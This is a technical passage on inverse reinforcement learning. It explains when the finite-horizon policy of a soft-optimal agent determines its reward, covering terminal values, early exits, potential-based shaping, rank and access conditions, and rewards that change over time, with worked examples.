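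Suppose an analyst sees only the first nine decisions and assumes g = 0 and a time-constant reward. At the ninth decision, going to R is worth 1 more than going to L, and since the analyst assumes nothing of value comes after it, this difference must come from the reward for the action. The difference is also 1 at the eighth decision. The reward for the action already accounts for it, so the two rooms must be worth the same at the ninth. The only reward that satisfies both conditions, up to a constant, is 1 for each arrival in R. This reward fits all nine decisions exactly, but it predicts that the agent will go to R with probability 0.731 at the tenth, when the true probability is 0.5. Given all ten decisions and the same assumptions, the analyst would have recovered the original reward for steps begun in R.

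### Episodes that can end early

So far every episode has contained exactly T decisions, so adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the policy. Now suppose some action leads to an absorbing state, where the agent stays until time T and earns a reward that the observer knows to be zero. An agent that enters this state early does not receive the constant for the remaining steps, so a positive constant makes entering it less attractive and a negative one makes it more attractive.

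The smallest example has one live state, two decisions and λ = γ = 1. Continuing gives a reward of 1, exiting gives 0, and there is no terminal reward. At t = 1 the values of continuing and exiting are 1 and 0, so the agent continues with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731, and the soft value of the live state is log(1 + e) = 1.313. At t = 0 the values are 1 + 1.313 = 2.313 and 0, so the agent continues with probability 0.910. Adding a constant to both rewards changes only the earlier probability.

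| Continuing pays | Exiting pays | Probability of continuing at t = 0 | Probability of continuing at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.788 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.910 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.731 |

An observer can reverse this calculation to recover the payoffs. Let c and x be the unknown payoffs for continuing and exiting, assumed to be the same at both decisions. The log-odds at t = 1 are log(0.731/0.269) = 1, so c − x = 1. The identity λ log π = Q − V gives a soft value at t = 1 of x − log 0.269 = x + 1.313. The log-odds at t = 0 are 2.313, and they equal c + (x + 1.313) − x = c + 1.313. So c = 1 and x = 0, with no undetermined additive constant.

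Early endings reveal a constant added to the reward only if the agent has some control over them. Adding the constant leaves the policy unchanged exactly when, in every state and at every time, all actions lead to the same expected discounted number of remaining steps. For example, the policy would not change if each step ended the episode with probability 0.1 regardless of the action. It would also not change if there were only one decision, since continuing and exiting would each collect the constant once.

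Exact recovery also requires the payoffs to be the same at both decisions. If they could differ, the observer would have to find four payoffs from two probabilities, which would leave two degrees of freedom. The observer must also know what the live state is worth at time T. Otherwise, raising the exit payoff from 0 to 5 and giving a reward of 5 for being in the live state at the end would leave both probabilities unchanged. At t = 1, for example, continuing would be worth 1 + 5 = 6 and exiting 5, so the difference would still be 1.

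The table below gives the number of dimensions that stay free, where n counts only the live states. The last column gives the minimum, and some environments leave more free.

| Length of episodes | Terminal reward of live states | Free if the running reward may vary | Fewest free if it is time-constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always T decisions | Known | Tn | 1 |
| Always T decisions | Unknown | (T+1)n | n + 1 |
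| Can end early, zero afterwards | Known | Tn | 0 |
| Can end early, zero afterwards | Unknown | (T+1)n | n |

For the value after exit to be zero, the entropy bonus must be zero too. Software often represents an absorbing state as an ordinary state in which every action leads back to the same state. A soft-optimal agent there still collects λ times the logarithm of the number of actions at every remaining step. In the example, leaving at t = 0 would then be worth log 2 = 0.693, and the probability of continuing would fall from 0.910 to 0.835. An observer who didn't know about this bonus would infer a reward of −0.693 for exiting and 0.307 for continuing. Giving the absorbing state only one action removes the bonus.

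### Mortgage default as a way out

*Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model* (Bajari, Chu and colleagues, 2016) uses early endings to learn about the preferences of subprime mortgage borrowers, who can keep paying, prepay the loan or default. The horizon is the maturity of the loan, and time is the loan's age. The paper treats default as a terminating action, one whose value doesn't depend on any later choice in the model. Borrowers still make decisions after they lose the house, so the payoff from default is a single number that stands for the value of their whole future after default.

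A terminating action simplifies the recursion, as in the one-state example. Write x(s) for the payoff from exiting in state s. The identity gives the soft value of the next state as x(s′) − λ log π_{t+1}(exit | s′), so for any other action a

λ log [π_t(a | s) / π_t(exit | s)] = r(s, a) − x(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [x(s′) − λ log π_{t+1}(exit | s′)].

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown value function, only payoffs, the discount factor and next period's probability of exit. The estimator of Bajari and colleagues therefore needs neither backward induction nor simulation of future paths. The formula holds for the entropy model and for Gumbel shocks, which they use in their simulations. Their theory also allows other shock distributions.

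The observer can also use the equation to find γ, which the earlier sections took as given. If payoffs don't change as the loan ages, only the probability of exit changes on the right-hand side. Suppose that the agent with one live state has three decisions and continues with probabilities 0.968, 0.910 and 0.731, so the log-odds are 3.408, 2.313 and 1. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the log-odds fall by 1.094, and −log π_{t+1}(exit) also falls by 1.094, from 2.408 to 1.313. The ratio of the two changes is γ = 1. The observer can then recover both payoffs from the last two decisions as before.

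The calculation relies heavily on the rewards being constant over time. If the reward for continuing were 1.1 instead of 1 at t = 0 only, the same ratio would give γ = 1.09, because the method attributes every change in behaviour over time to the approaching end. With many states, recovering x(s) in each also requires the transition law to provide enough variation.

The borrowers in the data lived in 20 American metropolitan areas. Their average mortgage rate corresponds to a discount factor of 0.993 a month, which a researcher might otherwise assume. Bajari and colleagues report that estimating the discount factor instead was crucial for predicting what borrowers would do under changed conditions. In their simulations, it was also crucial to recover the payoffs of all three actions instead of setting one to zero, as researchers commonly do. The simulations provide firmer evidence because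 the true payoffs are known. The result for real borrowers depends on whether payoffs stay constant as a loan ages. If borrowers grew more attached to their houses, for example, that would look like a different discount factor.

A footnote by Bajari and colleagues gives a change in payoffs that would go undetected if the final payoffs were unrestricted. The payoff from default rises by c at every date, and the other two payoffs rise by (1 − γ)c before the final date and by c at the final date. Every choice probability stays the same. This is stationary shaping with a potential of c in every live state and zero after default. The increase at the final date is the full c because no payoffs follow it. To recover the payoffs, the researcher therefore has to know how those at the final date relate to the earlier ones, though they need not be equal. In the simulations, paying or prepaying is worth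 2 more at the final date, and the method works because the researcher knows this. For a real mortgage, where the last payment leaves the borrower owning the house outright, the researcher would have to justify a value for this difference.

Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, extend the approach to agents who discount hyperbolically. They also assume a finite horizon, a terminating action and payoffs that don't change over time, and they recover the discount factors and payoffs of both naive and sophisticated agents. For sophisticated agents, who foresee their own changes of mind, the method doesn't require observing the final period.

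### Shaping rewards and the state where an episode stops

Designers who add shaping rewards to speed up learning face the same issue in the forward direction. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping terms of Ng and colleagues telescope to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also derives. The agent can influence the final state s_N, so it behaves as if the designer had also added a terminal reward of Φ(s_N). In a process that never ends, the first term vanishes as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

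*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two goal states, each of which ends the episode. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10, and the other to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1000. With shaping, the first action is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1000γ, so an agent that always takes the best action picks the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.101. But shaping changes a soft-optimal agent's action probabilities for any positive γ, because it reduces the gap between the two actions from 100 to 100 − 990γ.

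Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final move. This only moves the problem back one step, because the leftover term becomes γ^{N−1} Φ(s_{N−1}), and the agent can influence that state too. In 2017 he instead set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, including when it stops after a fixed number of steps. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) states explicitly that this makes the potential time-dependent, equal to Φ until the last step and zero there, even if the length of the episode varies. For a fixed horizon, this is the time-indexed potential with φ_t = −Φ before T and φ_T = 0, so Grześ's rule is the condition for a known terminal reward.

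He also shows that in undiscounted tasks that are certain to reach a goal, a potential equal to the same constant C at every goal does no harm. With discounting, the leftover γ^N C depends on when the agent arrives. If γ = 0.9 and C = 100, ending after 5 steps leaves 59 and ending after 10 leaves 35, so the agent benefits from finishing sooner. The general condition in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and setting the potential to zero at the end is the usual way to meet it.

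Training software routinely stops episodes of a never-ending task after some number of steps H, which makes an arbitrary state final. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) identifies the resulting leftover term, γ^H Φ(s_H), as a bias in what the agent learns. The size of this bias depends on H and γ. With γ = 0.99, γ^H is 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

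Some designers accept the bias on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give a reward only for reaching a goal. With a zero potential at the end, every episode that misses the goal has the same total reward, whether the agent stopped one step short or never moved. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials in the final states, which rewards getting close. This may be worthwhile for faster learning, but it changes which behaviour is optimal.

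Anyone who infers a reward from such an agent has to account for the value of Φ at the end of the episode. Suppose the designer's reward r does not depend on time, the true terminal reward is zero, and a soft-optimal agent learned from r plus shaping with a non-zero Φ at the end. An observer who assumes a terminal reward of g = 0 recovers a class of rewards that includes the shaped reward, but it includes r only if removing the leftover Φ term would not have changed the policy. To be sure the class includes r, the observer has to set g = Φ, even though the designer never specified a terminal reward.

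### Signs that someone assumed a terminal value

Because the fit can't expose a wrong terminal value, a reader has to look for it in how the analysis was done.

- The recursion starts from V_T = 0, or the formulas leave out g, and the analyst gives no reason why the agent should be indifferent between final states. In a task whose rules say that nothing after time T counts, the rules are the reason.
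- The length of the recordings reflects the size of a file or the patience of the person recording, and the agent carried on afterwards.
- Someone claims to have identified a time-constant reward up to a constant, using only fixed-length episodes, and doesn't say what g is. Without g, at least n + 1 dimensions of the pair (r, g) stay free.
- The recovered reward changes when the analyst drops the last few decisions and fits it again, as the two-room reward did when the tenth decision was missing. Rerunning the recursion from several different terminal values is an equally cheap check, and it shows which conclusions depend on g.
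- A reward that may vary over time is smooth until the last decision and then jumps. A missing terminal reward would produce this pattern, because setting g to zero pushes γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′) into that one step.
- In a task with early exits, the analyst reports whether each step is pleasant or costly for the agent, but not what the agent receives after leaving. If the software keeps paying an entropy bonus in the absorbing state, or the agent goes on to something else that it values, the reported sign may be wrong.

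## Testing whether a reward that is constant in time can be identified

Suppose the observer knows the terminal reward g and assumes that the running reward is the same function r(s, a) at every step. At time t the agent has T − t decisions left, and it chooses as it would at the start of an episode of T − t decisions with the same reward. The policies π_0, …, π_{T−1} are therefore the agent's policies for the same reward with T, T−1, …, 1 decisions left.

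A time-constant reward has nk unknowns instead of Tnk, while the policy still gives Tn(k−1) equations, so there are more equations than unknowns once T is large enough. Then there may be no time-constant reward that fits the policy, and if one does fit, it may be unique up to an additive constant. Uniqueness is possible only because g is known.

### Whether any constant reward fits

Under the two-room policy from the first table, the agent is equally likely to stay or move at t = 1, so in any given room both actions earn the same reward at that step, V_1(s) − 0.693. If the reward is constant in time, both actions also earn the same reward at t = 0, and any preference the agent shows then must come from the difference between V_1(R) and V_1(L).

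The observer can now compute V_1(R) − V_1(L) in two ways. In L at t = 0, the log-odds of moving are log(0.731/0.269) = 1, so the difference is 1. In R at t = 0, the log-odds of staying are also 1, which gives the same difference. A constant reward therefore fits, and it must be 1 higher in R than in L.

If the agent in R had stayed with probability 0.6, the second reading would have been log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. No constant reward produces both readings, but a reward that changes over time can, for example if the reward for staying in R is 0.595 lower at t = 0 than at t = 1.

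For larger problems, the same comparison becomes a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the reward r(s, a) and the soft values v_t(s), and there is one equation for every action in every state that the agent can occupy at time t:

r(s, a) − v_t(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′) = λ log π_t(a | s), with v_T = g.

Shehab and colleagues prove, for g = 0, that a time-indexed policy is soft-optimal for some reward that is constant in time exactly when this system has a solution. A known g only adds a known term to the equations for the last decision. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* applies the same test to part of an episode, which can show when a reward switches.

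The test becomes stricter as the episode gets longer. When the policy determines the reward up to a constant and the observer knows the policy everywhere, the policy must satisfy Tn(k−1) − nk + 1 separate conditions. In the two-room example, that is 1 condition for two decisions and 17 for ten. A policy picked at random would almost certainly fail even a single condition.

A failure means either that the reward changed during the episode or that something else in the model is wrong, such as the transition law, the discounting or the exponential choice rule. The test can't tell these apart. It also misses some errors altogether:

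- Assuming the wrong temperature multiplies both sides of every equation by the same factor when g = 0, so the test passes and the recovered reward has the wrong scale.
- A wrong g never shows up, because stationary shaping absorbs it.
- A wrong discount factor sometimes gets through. If the observer of the two rooms assumes γ = 0.5, both readings become 2. They still agree, but the recovered reward for R is then twice as large as it should be.

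Passing the test shows only that a constant reward can explain the behaviour, not that the reward was constant. For example, the reward in the earlier table that favours L at the last decision changes over time but gives the same policy as the original.

### Path totals in deterministic environments

Whether the solution is unique is a separate question, which Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) answered in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for deterministic transitions with λ = 1 and no terminal reward. In that setting, the probability of a path from a fixed start is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the log-ratio of two paths' probabilities is the difference between their totals. The observer therefore learns every total up to one shared constant, and must then work back from the totals to the rewards of individual actions.

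With γ = 1, a path's total is the number of times it uses each state–action pair, multiplied by that pair's reward and added up. Kim and colleagues collect these counts in a matrix with one row per path and one column per pair. The policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix equals the number of pairs. For two decisions starting in L, the four paths give these rows:

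| Path | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Move, move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rank is 4, so two decisions are enough to identify a reward that is constant in time. However, an observer who sees only these episodes never sees the agent in R at t = 0, and so gets only one measurement of V_1(R) − V_1(L). If a constant reward exists, it is unique, but the data cannot show that none exists.

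Listing every path is impractical for long episodes, so Kim and colleagues also give a condition on the environment's graph. The graph has a point for each state–action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first. It is coverable if, for some starting pair and some number of steps T_0, the agent could be at any pair after T_0 steps. If every pair can be reached from every other, coverability is necessary for identification at any horizon, and it is sufficient once the episode has at least 2T_0 + 1 decisions. The paper numbers decisions from 0 to T, so it states this bound as T ≥ 2T_0. For the two rooms T_0 = 2, so the bound requires five decisions, although two are enough.

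For graphs of this kind, being coverable is the same as being aperiodic, which means that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A computer can check this in time proportional to the number of arrows. If even one action leaves the agent where it is, the graph has a cycle of length 1 and is therefore aperiodic. Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value in a maze with cheese and traps should use a maze that lets the mouse stay put.

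### Full access and full action rank

The finite-horizon theorem of Cao and colleagues extends this result to random transitions, any known terminal reward and any discount factor. It rests on two conditions:

- Full access: from the starting state s_0, the agent could be in any state at the time of the last decision, T−1.
- Full action rank: fix a sequence of actions in advance and compute the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in each state from time 0 to T−1. These counts form one row of n numbers per sequence, and the rows span n dimensions.

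If both hold, the time-indexed policy and g determine a constant reward up to a constant, provided that one exists.

The proof starts from the inversion formula for the last decision, where the only unknown is the soft value V_{T−1}, written v below. This reduces the number of unknowns in a constant reward from nk to n. The theorem needs full access because this step uses the policy at the last decision in every state.

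Because the reward is constant, the same r applies at every earlier time t. Putting the formula for r into λ log π_t = Q_t − V_t gives

V_t(s) = v(s) + u_t(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′),

where u_t(s, a) = λ log[π_{T−1}(a | s)/π_t(a | s)] − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) g(s′) is known. This equation holds for every action, including those that the agent rarely takes, so the observer may follow any sequence of actions. Starting from s_0 and replacing V_1, then V_2, and so on until only V_{T−1} = v is left gives

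V_0(s_0) = Σ_s D(s) v(s) + G.

D(s) is the expected discounted count of state s under the chosen sequence, and the observer can compute the number G from the policy, P and g. Each sequence gives one such equation, with its own D and G but the same V_0(s_0).

Suppose that two functions v and v′ satisfy all the equations, and let d = v′ − v. Then Σ_s D(s) d(s) equals the same number c for every sequence. Every constant d satisfies this condition, because the counts in each row add up to 1 + γ + … + γ^{T−1}. If the rows span n dimensions, no other d does. So the observer knows v up to a constant, and with it the reward.

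In a deterministic environment with full access, the converse is also true. If the rows span fewer than n dimensions, some non-constant d sums to zero along every path. Adding d(s) to the reward then leaves every path's total reward unchanged, so the policy stays the same.

### When outcomes are random

Cao and colleagues also state the converse for random transitions, but it fails in that case because the action sequences in the definition can't depend on which states the agent reaches, as its policy does. A small example has three states, X, Y and Z, and two actions. In X, the first action keeps the agent there and the second moves it to Y or Z with probability 0.5 each. In Y and Z, the first action keeps the agent in its current state and the second moves it from Y to Z or from Z to Y. The agent starts in X and makes three decisions, with γ = 1.

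An action sequence fixed in advance never makes Y more likely than Z. The only rows are (3, 0, 0), (2, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1), which span two dimensions, so the environment lacks full action rank. Yet the choice in Y at t = 1 reveals V_2(Y) − V_2(Z), and the choice in X at t = 1 reveals how V_2(X) compares with the average of the other two. Every state is possible at the last decision, so the policy still determines the reward up to a constant. Counting plans whose actions may depend on the state fixes the criterion. For example, a plan that goes to Y or Z and then stays in Y or switches to it gives the row (1, 1.5, 0.5), which raises the rank to 3.

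Full action rank is therefore enough to identify the reward up to a constant, but in a random environment the reward may be identifiable without it. The linear system from the existence test gives a definite answer. Shehab and colleagues show that the policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the reward part of every solution is constant after the system's right-hand side and g are set to zero.

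Solving the linear system also takes much less computation than checking the rank condition. In one of their experiments, an agent makes 15 decisions on a 5-by-5 grid with four actions. The rank condition involves 4¹⁴ action sequences, about 268 million, since the last action doesn't affect the counts. The linear system has at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns.

Each action on this grid succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The linear test shows that the policy determines the reward up to a constant from any starting cell. A corollary by Cao and colleagues covers random transitions if, in every state, the actions produce as many linearly independent distributions over next states as there are possible next states. The grid fails this condition because an interior cell has five possible next states and only four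 actions. Since the reward is still determined up to a constant, the condition is stricter than necessary.

At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues consider an environment where every action leads to a uniformly random state. Every state is possible at every time after the first, so there is full access with two or more decisions. But the agent cannot influence where it goes, so adding 10 to the reward for being in one state would not change its policy.

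### Three states and one choice

Cao and colleagues illustrate the deterministic case with states A, B and C. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. It starts in A, and γ = 1. The table below lists every path for episodes of four and five decisions, with the number of decisions the agent makes in each state.

| Decisions | States at times 0 to T−1 | Times in A | Times in B | Times in C |
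|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | A, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A, C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A, B, A, B, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | A, B, A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With four decisions, the last state can be A, B or C, so the agent has full access. But two of the three rows are the same, and the rank is 2. Adding 1 to the reward of A and subtracting 1 from the rewards of B and C leaves the total of every path unchanged (2 − 2 = 0 or 2 − 1 − 1 = 0), so the policy stays the same. With five decisions, the rows (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) have determinant 5, so the rank is 3 and the policy determines the reward up to a constant.

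To locate the missing information, suppose that λ = 1, g = 0, and a step earns 1 if it starts in C and 0 otherwise. The altered reward is then 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The agent makes a choice only in A, and that choice depends only on how many decisions are left.

| Decisions left when in A | Probability of choosing C, original reward | Probability of choosing C, altered reward |
|---|---|---|
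| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 0.366 |

The two rewards lead to very different choices in A when three decisions are left. In an episode of four decisions, three are left at t = 1, but the agent has just left A and must be in B or C. It can be in A only with four, two or one decisions left, when the two rewards lead to the same choices. In an episode of five decisions, the agent can be in A at t = 2, when three are left.

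Seeing the choice in A at t = 1 would therefore settle the case of four decisions. Going to B from there means being in B and then A, and going to C means being in C and then B, so the choice reveals how the reward of A compares with that of C. The choice at t = 2 already compares B with C. An observer could see the choice in A at t = 1 by starting some episodes in B, since the agent is then always in A at that time. If the agent is software, the observer could instead query its policy in A at t = 1, subject to the earlier warning about situations that never arose in training.

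The four-decision episode can't determine the reward, but it can test whether any constant reward is consistent with the policy. If the reward is constant, the log-odds of C with four decisions left must equal the log-odds of C with two left plus log(p₂/p₁), where p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities of choosing B with two decisions left and one decision left. In the table, this sum is 1 + log(0.269/0.5) = 0.380, which corresponds to the probability of 0.594 for C. No constant reward can produce a policy that violates this equation.

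General bounds require longer episodes than this example needs. Let d be the number of steps needed to reach the state farthest from the start. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment T ≥ d + 1 is enough if the agent can stay in its starting state, and T ≥ d + RR′ is enough if cycles of coprime lengths R and R′ pass through that state. Here d = 1 and the cycles have lengths 2 and 3, so the bound is 7. Kim and colleagues' bound is 11 decisions, because the shortest time after which every state–action pair is possible is T_0 = 5. In the two rooms, by contrast, the agent can stay in L and d = 1, so Cao and colleagues' first bound is 2, which is exactly what is needed.

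An observer with short recordings should therefore run the rank test on the actual environment before concluding that the episodes are too short.

### Rewards that no horizon reveals

Longer episodes do not always make the reward identifiable. Cao and colleagues show that if episodes from s_0 determine, up to a constant, a reward that does not change over time, then the environment has full access at some horizon at least as long as the one observed. They prove this by considering the ways an environment can lack full access, the simplest being a state the agent can never reach.

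A state that the agent leaves and can never enter again causes a similar problem. If an episode starts in such a state and the agent has to leave at once, it collects that state's reward exactly once whatever it does, so any value of that reward is consistent with the policy. Shehab and colleagues tested their grid with a wall beside the left column, where the agent starts in the bottom corner and can only move up until it passes the wall. The rewards of the cells along the wall could not be determined from the policy. They also tested a grid with a strip of cells that the agent could leave but not re-enter, and the rewards in the strip were undetermined when the agent started there.

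Prior knowledge can fill such gaps. Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, on the grid with the wall, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to them. The policy then determined the reward up to an additive constant for all four placements they tried. For three of them it determined the constant too, because no nonzero weighted sum of the two distances was the same in every cell.

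Periodic environments are harder to spot, because the agent may visit every state many times. In these environments, the states fall into groups that the agent always visits in a fixed order. Adding c to the reward of every state in one group and subtracting c/γ from every state in the next changes each path's total by the same amount, since the time step alone determines which group the agent is in. For example, an agent that must move at every step on a grid colored like a chessboard alternates between dark and light squares, so the observer can't tell whether dark squares earn 1 more and light squares 1 less. When Shehab and colleagues removed the option to stay in place from their original grid, the policy no longer determined the reward.

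In these environments, the existence test can still pass. The observer then has a constant reward that reproduces all of the behaviour, but cannot tell that other constant rewards do too without also checking the rank.

### Rewards that are only barely determined

The rank condition either holds or fails, but an observer who estimates probabilities from data also needs to know how much a small error affects the recovered reward. The three-state example with four decisions has rank 2 only because γ is exactly 1. With γ = 0.99 the rank is 3 and, by the theorem, the policy determines the reward up to a constant.

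In practice, the reward is barely identifiable. Adding 0.99 to the reward of A and subtracting 1 from the rewards of B and C leaves the totals of the first two paths unchanged and changes the total of the third by γ⁴ − γ², or about −0.02. The only visible effect is a shift of 0.02 in the log-odds of the first choice, which moves a probability of 0.594 by about half a percentage point. Sampling error is at least that large unless the observer has more than 10,000 episodes. With five decisions, the same change in reward shifts the log-odds in A at t = 2 by about 1.95, which is about 100 times as much and easy to see in a modest sample.

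Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly its output responds to changes in different directions. They propose using the ratio of the largest to the smallest, excluding the one that is zero because adding a constant to the reward does not affect behaviour. A large ratio means that some other change in the reward has almost no effect on behaviour, so small errors in the probabilities can produce large errors in the reward. They make this recommendation for agents observed in two environments and note that it also applies to their finite-horizon results.

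*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of episodes. It measures this error using the curvature of the loss function, so errors count for little along directions in which behaviour hardly changes. The guarantee therefore allows a large error in the reward along such a direction, including the one in the example with γ = 0.99.

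## Recovering a reward that changes during the episode

The tests for a constant reward don't help when the agent's goals change, as when a thirsty mouse drinks and then heads home. If the observer lets the reward change freely at every step, the policy leaves Tn numbers in the reward undetermined. Between these extremes, the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the state, combines a few features, changes rarely, or changes slowly. Each assumption removes part of the ambiguity, but can fit the behaviour perfectly even when it is false.

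### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the observer assumes that r_t depends on the time and the state but not on the action, and doesn't know the terminal reward g. If two such rewards r and r′ have the same soft-optimal policy, then

r′_t(s) − r_t(s) = φ_t(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) φ_{t+1}(s′).

The left-hand side and φ_t(s) don't depend on the action, so the sum can't either. In each state, the expected value of φ_{t+1} at the next step must therefore be the same for every action.

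Constant functions always meet this condition, and in many environments no others do. In those environments φ_1, …, φ_T are constants c_1, …, c_T, and

r′_t(s) = r_t(s) + c_t − γc_{t+1} for t = 1 to T−1,

g′(s) = g(s) + c_T,

r′_0(s) = r_0(s) + φ_0(s) − γc_1.

The condition doesn't restrict φ_0, because no action leads to the starting state. The policy therefore determines each of r_1, …, r_{T−1} and g up to a constant and leaves r_0 free. In total, n + T numbers are free instead of (T+1)n. Because each step has its own constant, an observer can compare the rewards of two states at the same step after step 0, but can't tell whether a state has a higher reward at step 3 than at step 5.

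In the two rooms, the agent chooses evenly at t = 1, so g must be the same in L and R. At t = 0 the log-odds of going to R are 1, so V_1(R) − V_1(L) = 1. Both rooms offer the same two destinations at t = 1, so r_1 is 1 higher in R than in L. The agent collects r_0 before its first action has any effect, so a reward of 1,000 for starting in L would fit the policy equally well.

To recover such a reward in general, pick a reference action b. At each decision time, the log-ratios of the action probabilities give linear equations for the soft values one step later:

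λ log [π_t(a | s) / π_t(b | s)] = γ Σ_{s′} [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v_{t+1}(s′).

After solving these equations for v_1, …, v_T and choosing any v_0, the observer can compute the rewards from the inversion formula. The solution is unique up to a constant at each step exactly when the rows P(· | s, a) − P(· | s, b), taken over all states and actions, have rank n − 1. Cao and colleagues prove that an action-independent reward exists exactly when the corresponding infinite-horizon equations have a solution. They note that the same method covers finite horizons with time-varying rewards. The exception for r_0 arises only in the finite case.

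Each decision time supplies n(k−1) of these equations, and solving for the unknowns uses at most n−1 of them. The rest test the assumption. The two-room policy in which the agent in R stays with probability 0.6 at t = 0 failed the test for a constant reward. It fails here too, because it gives conflicting values for V_1(R) − V_1(L), so no state-only reward can explain it, even one that changes at every step.

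The last decision gives some information about g, whereas a good fit gives none when the reward is constant over time and may depend on the action. If the reward depends only on the state and g = 0, the agent must choose each action with equal probability at t = T−1. A probability of 0.731 there would show that the reward depends on the action, g is nonzero, or both.

For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can go to either from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, only constants meet the condition; otherwise, other functions do too. Their three-state example, in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A and C leads to B, has unlinked states because the agent never chooses between A and another state. With five decisions and a known g, 11 of the 15 numbers in a state-only reward that may change over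 time are free. When the reward was constant over time, five decisions left only a single constant free.

Passing the test doesn't show that the agent's reward depends only on the state. The two-room reward that favours L at the last decision depends on the action at t = 0, and it produces the same policy as the original reward. If it were the true reward, a state-only reward would still fit the policy exactly, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers R at the last decision.

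### Known features with changing weights

An observer may know which features the agent's reward depends on but not their weights. Shehab and colleagues handle this case by intersecting the set of rewards that fit the policy with the set of weighted sums of the features. If the intersection is empty, no weights reproduce the policy. Their rewards are constant over time, but the calculation extends to weights that change from step to step.

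Suppose the weights can change at each step, g is known, and no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Then the policy determines the weights at every step exactly when no nonzero weighted sum of the features depends on the state alone. At the last decision, a change in the weights leaves the policy the same only if it changes the reward by a function of the state alone, φ_{T−1}(s). If the features can't produce a nonzero function of this kind, then φ_{T−1} = 0, the weights at T−1 are unique, and the same argument applies one step earlier. Conversely, if some nonzero weighted sum depends only on the state, adding it to r_0 never changes the policy.

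Features such as the distance to a landmark depend only on the state, so their weights at t = 0 are always undetermined. In environments where only constants meet the condition of the previous subsection, the later weights are unique if no weighted sum of the features is constant unless all its weights are zero.

The choice of features can change the story completely. Consider two features for the two-room agent, with g = 0:

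- If the feature is 1 for a step begun in R, the weight at t = 1 is 1 and the weight at t = 0 is free.
- If the feature is 1 for an action that leads to R, the weights are exactly 1 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1.

Either feature alone fits the policy perfectly. An analyst who chose the second would find unique weights and conclude that the agent lost interest in R at the last decision, whereas the first implies that the agent still valued R then. Including both features makes the weights ambiguous again, because extra weight on beginning in R at t = 1 can be offset by less weight on going there at t = 0.

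### Rewards that rarely change

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, looks for the reward that reproduces the policy with the fewest switches, which are the times when the reward function changes. Problems that ask for the fewest changes are usually hard to solve exactly, but a greedy search works here. It assumes g = 0 and proceeds backwards:

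1. Find the longest stretch of decisions ending at T−1 that a constant reward can explain, using the linear test for whether any constant reward fits.
2. Pick any constant reward that fits, and compute the soft values at the start of the stretch.
3. Treat those values as the terminal reward for the decisions before, and repeat until t = 0.

If a constant reward explains a stretch of the episode, it also explains any part of that stretch. The search can therefore find the start of each stretch by bisection, solving about log T linear systems per switch.

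The guarantee relies on the paper's lemma that the soft values at the end of a stretch do not affect whether some constant reward fits it. If they did, a bad choice in step 2 could force an extra switch earlier in the episode. Given the lemma, no other solution can have its last switch earlier than the greedy solution's. By induction, the same holds for each earlier switch, so no other solution can have fewer switches.

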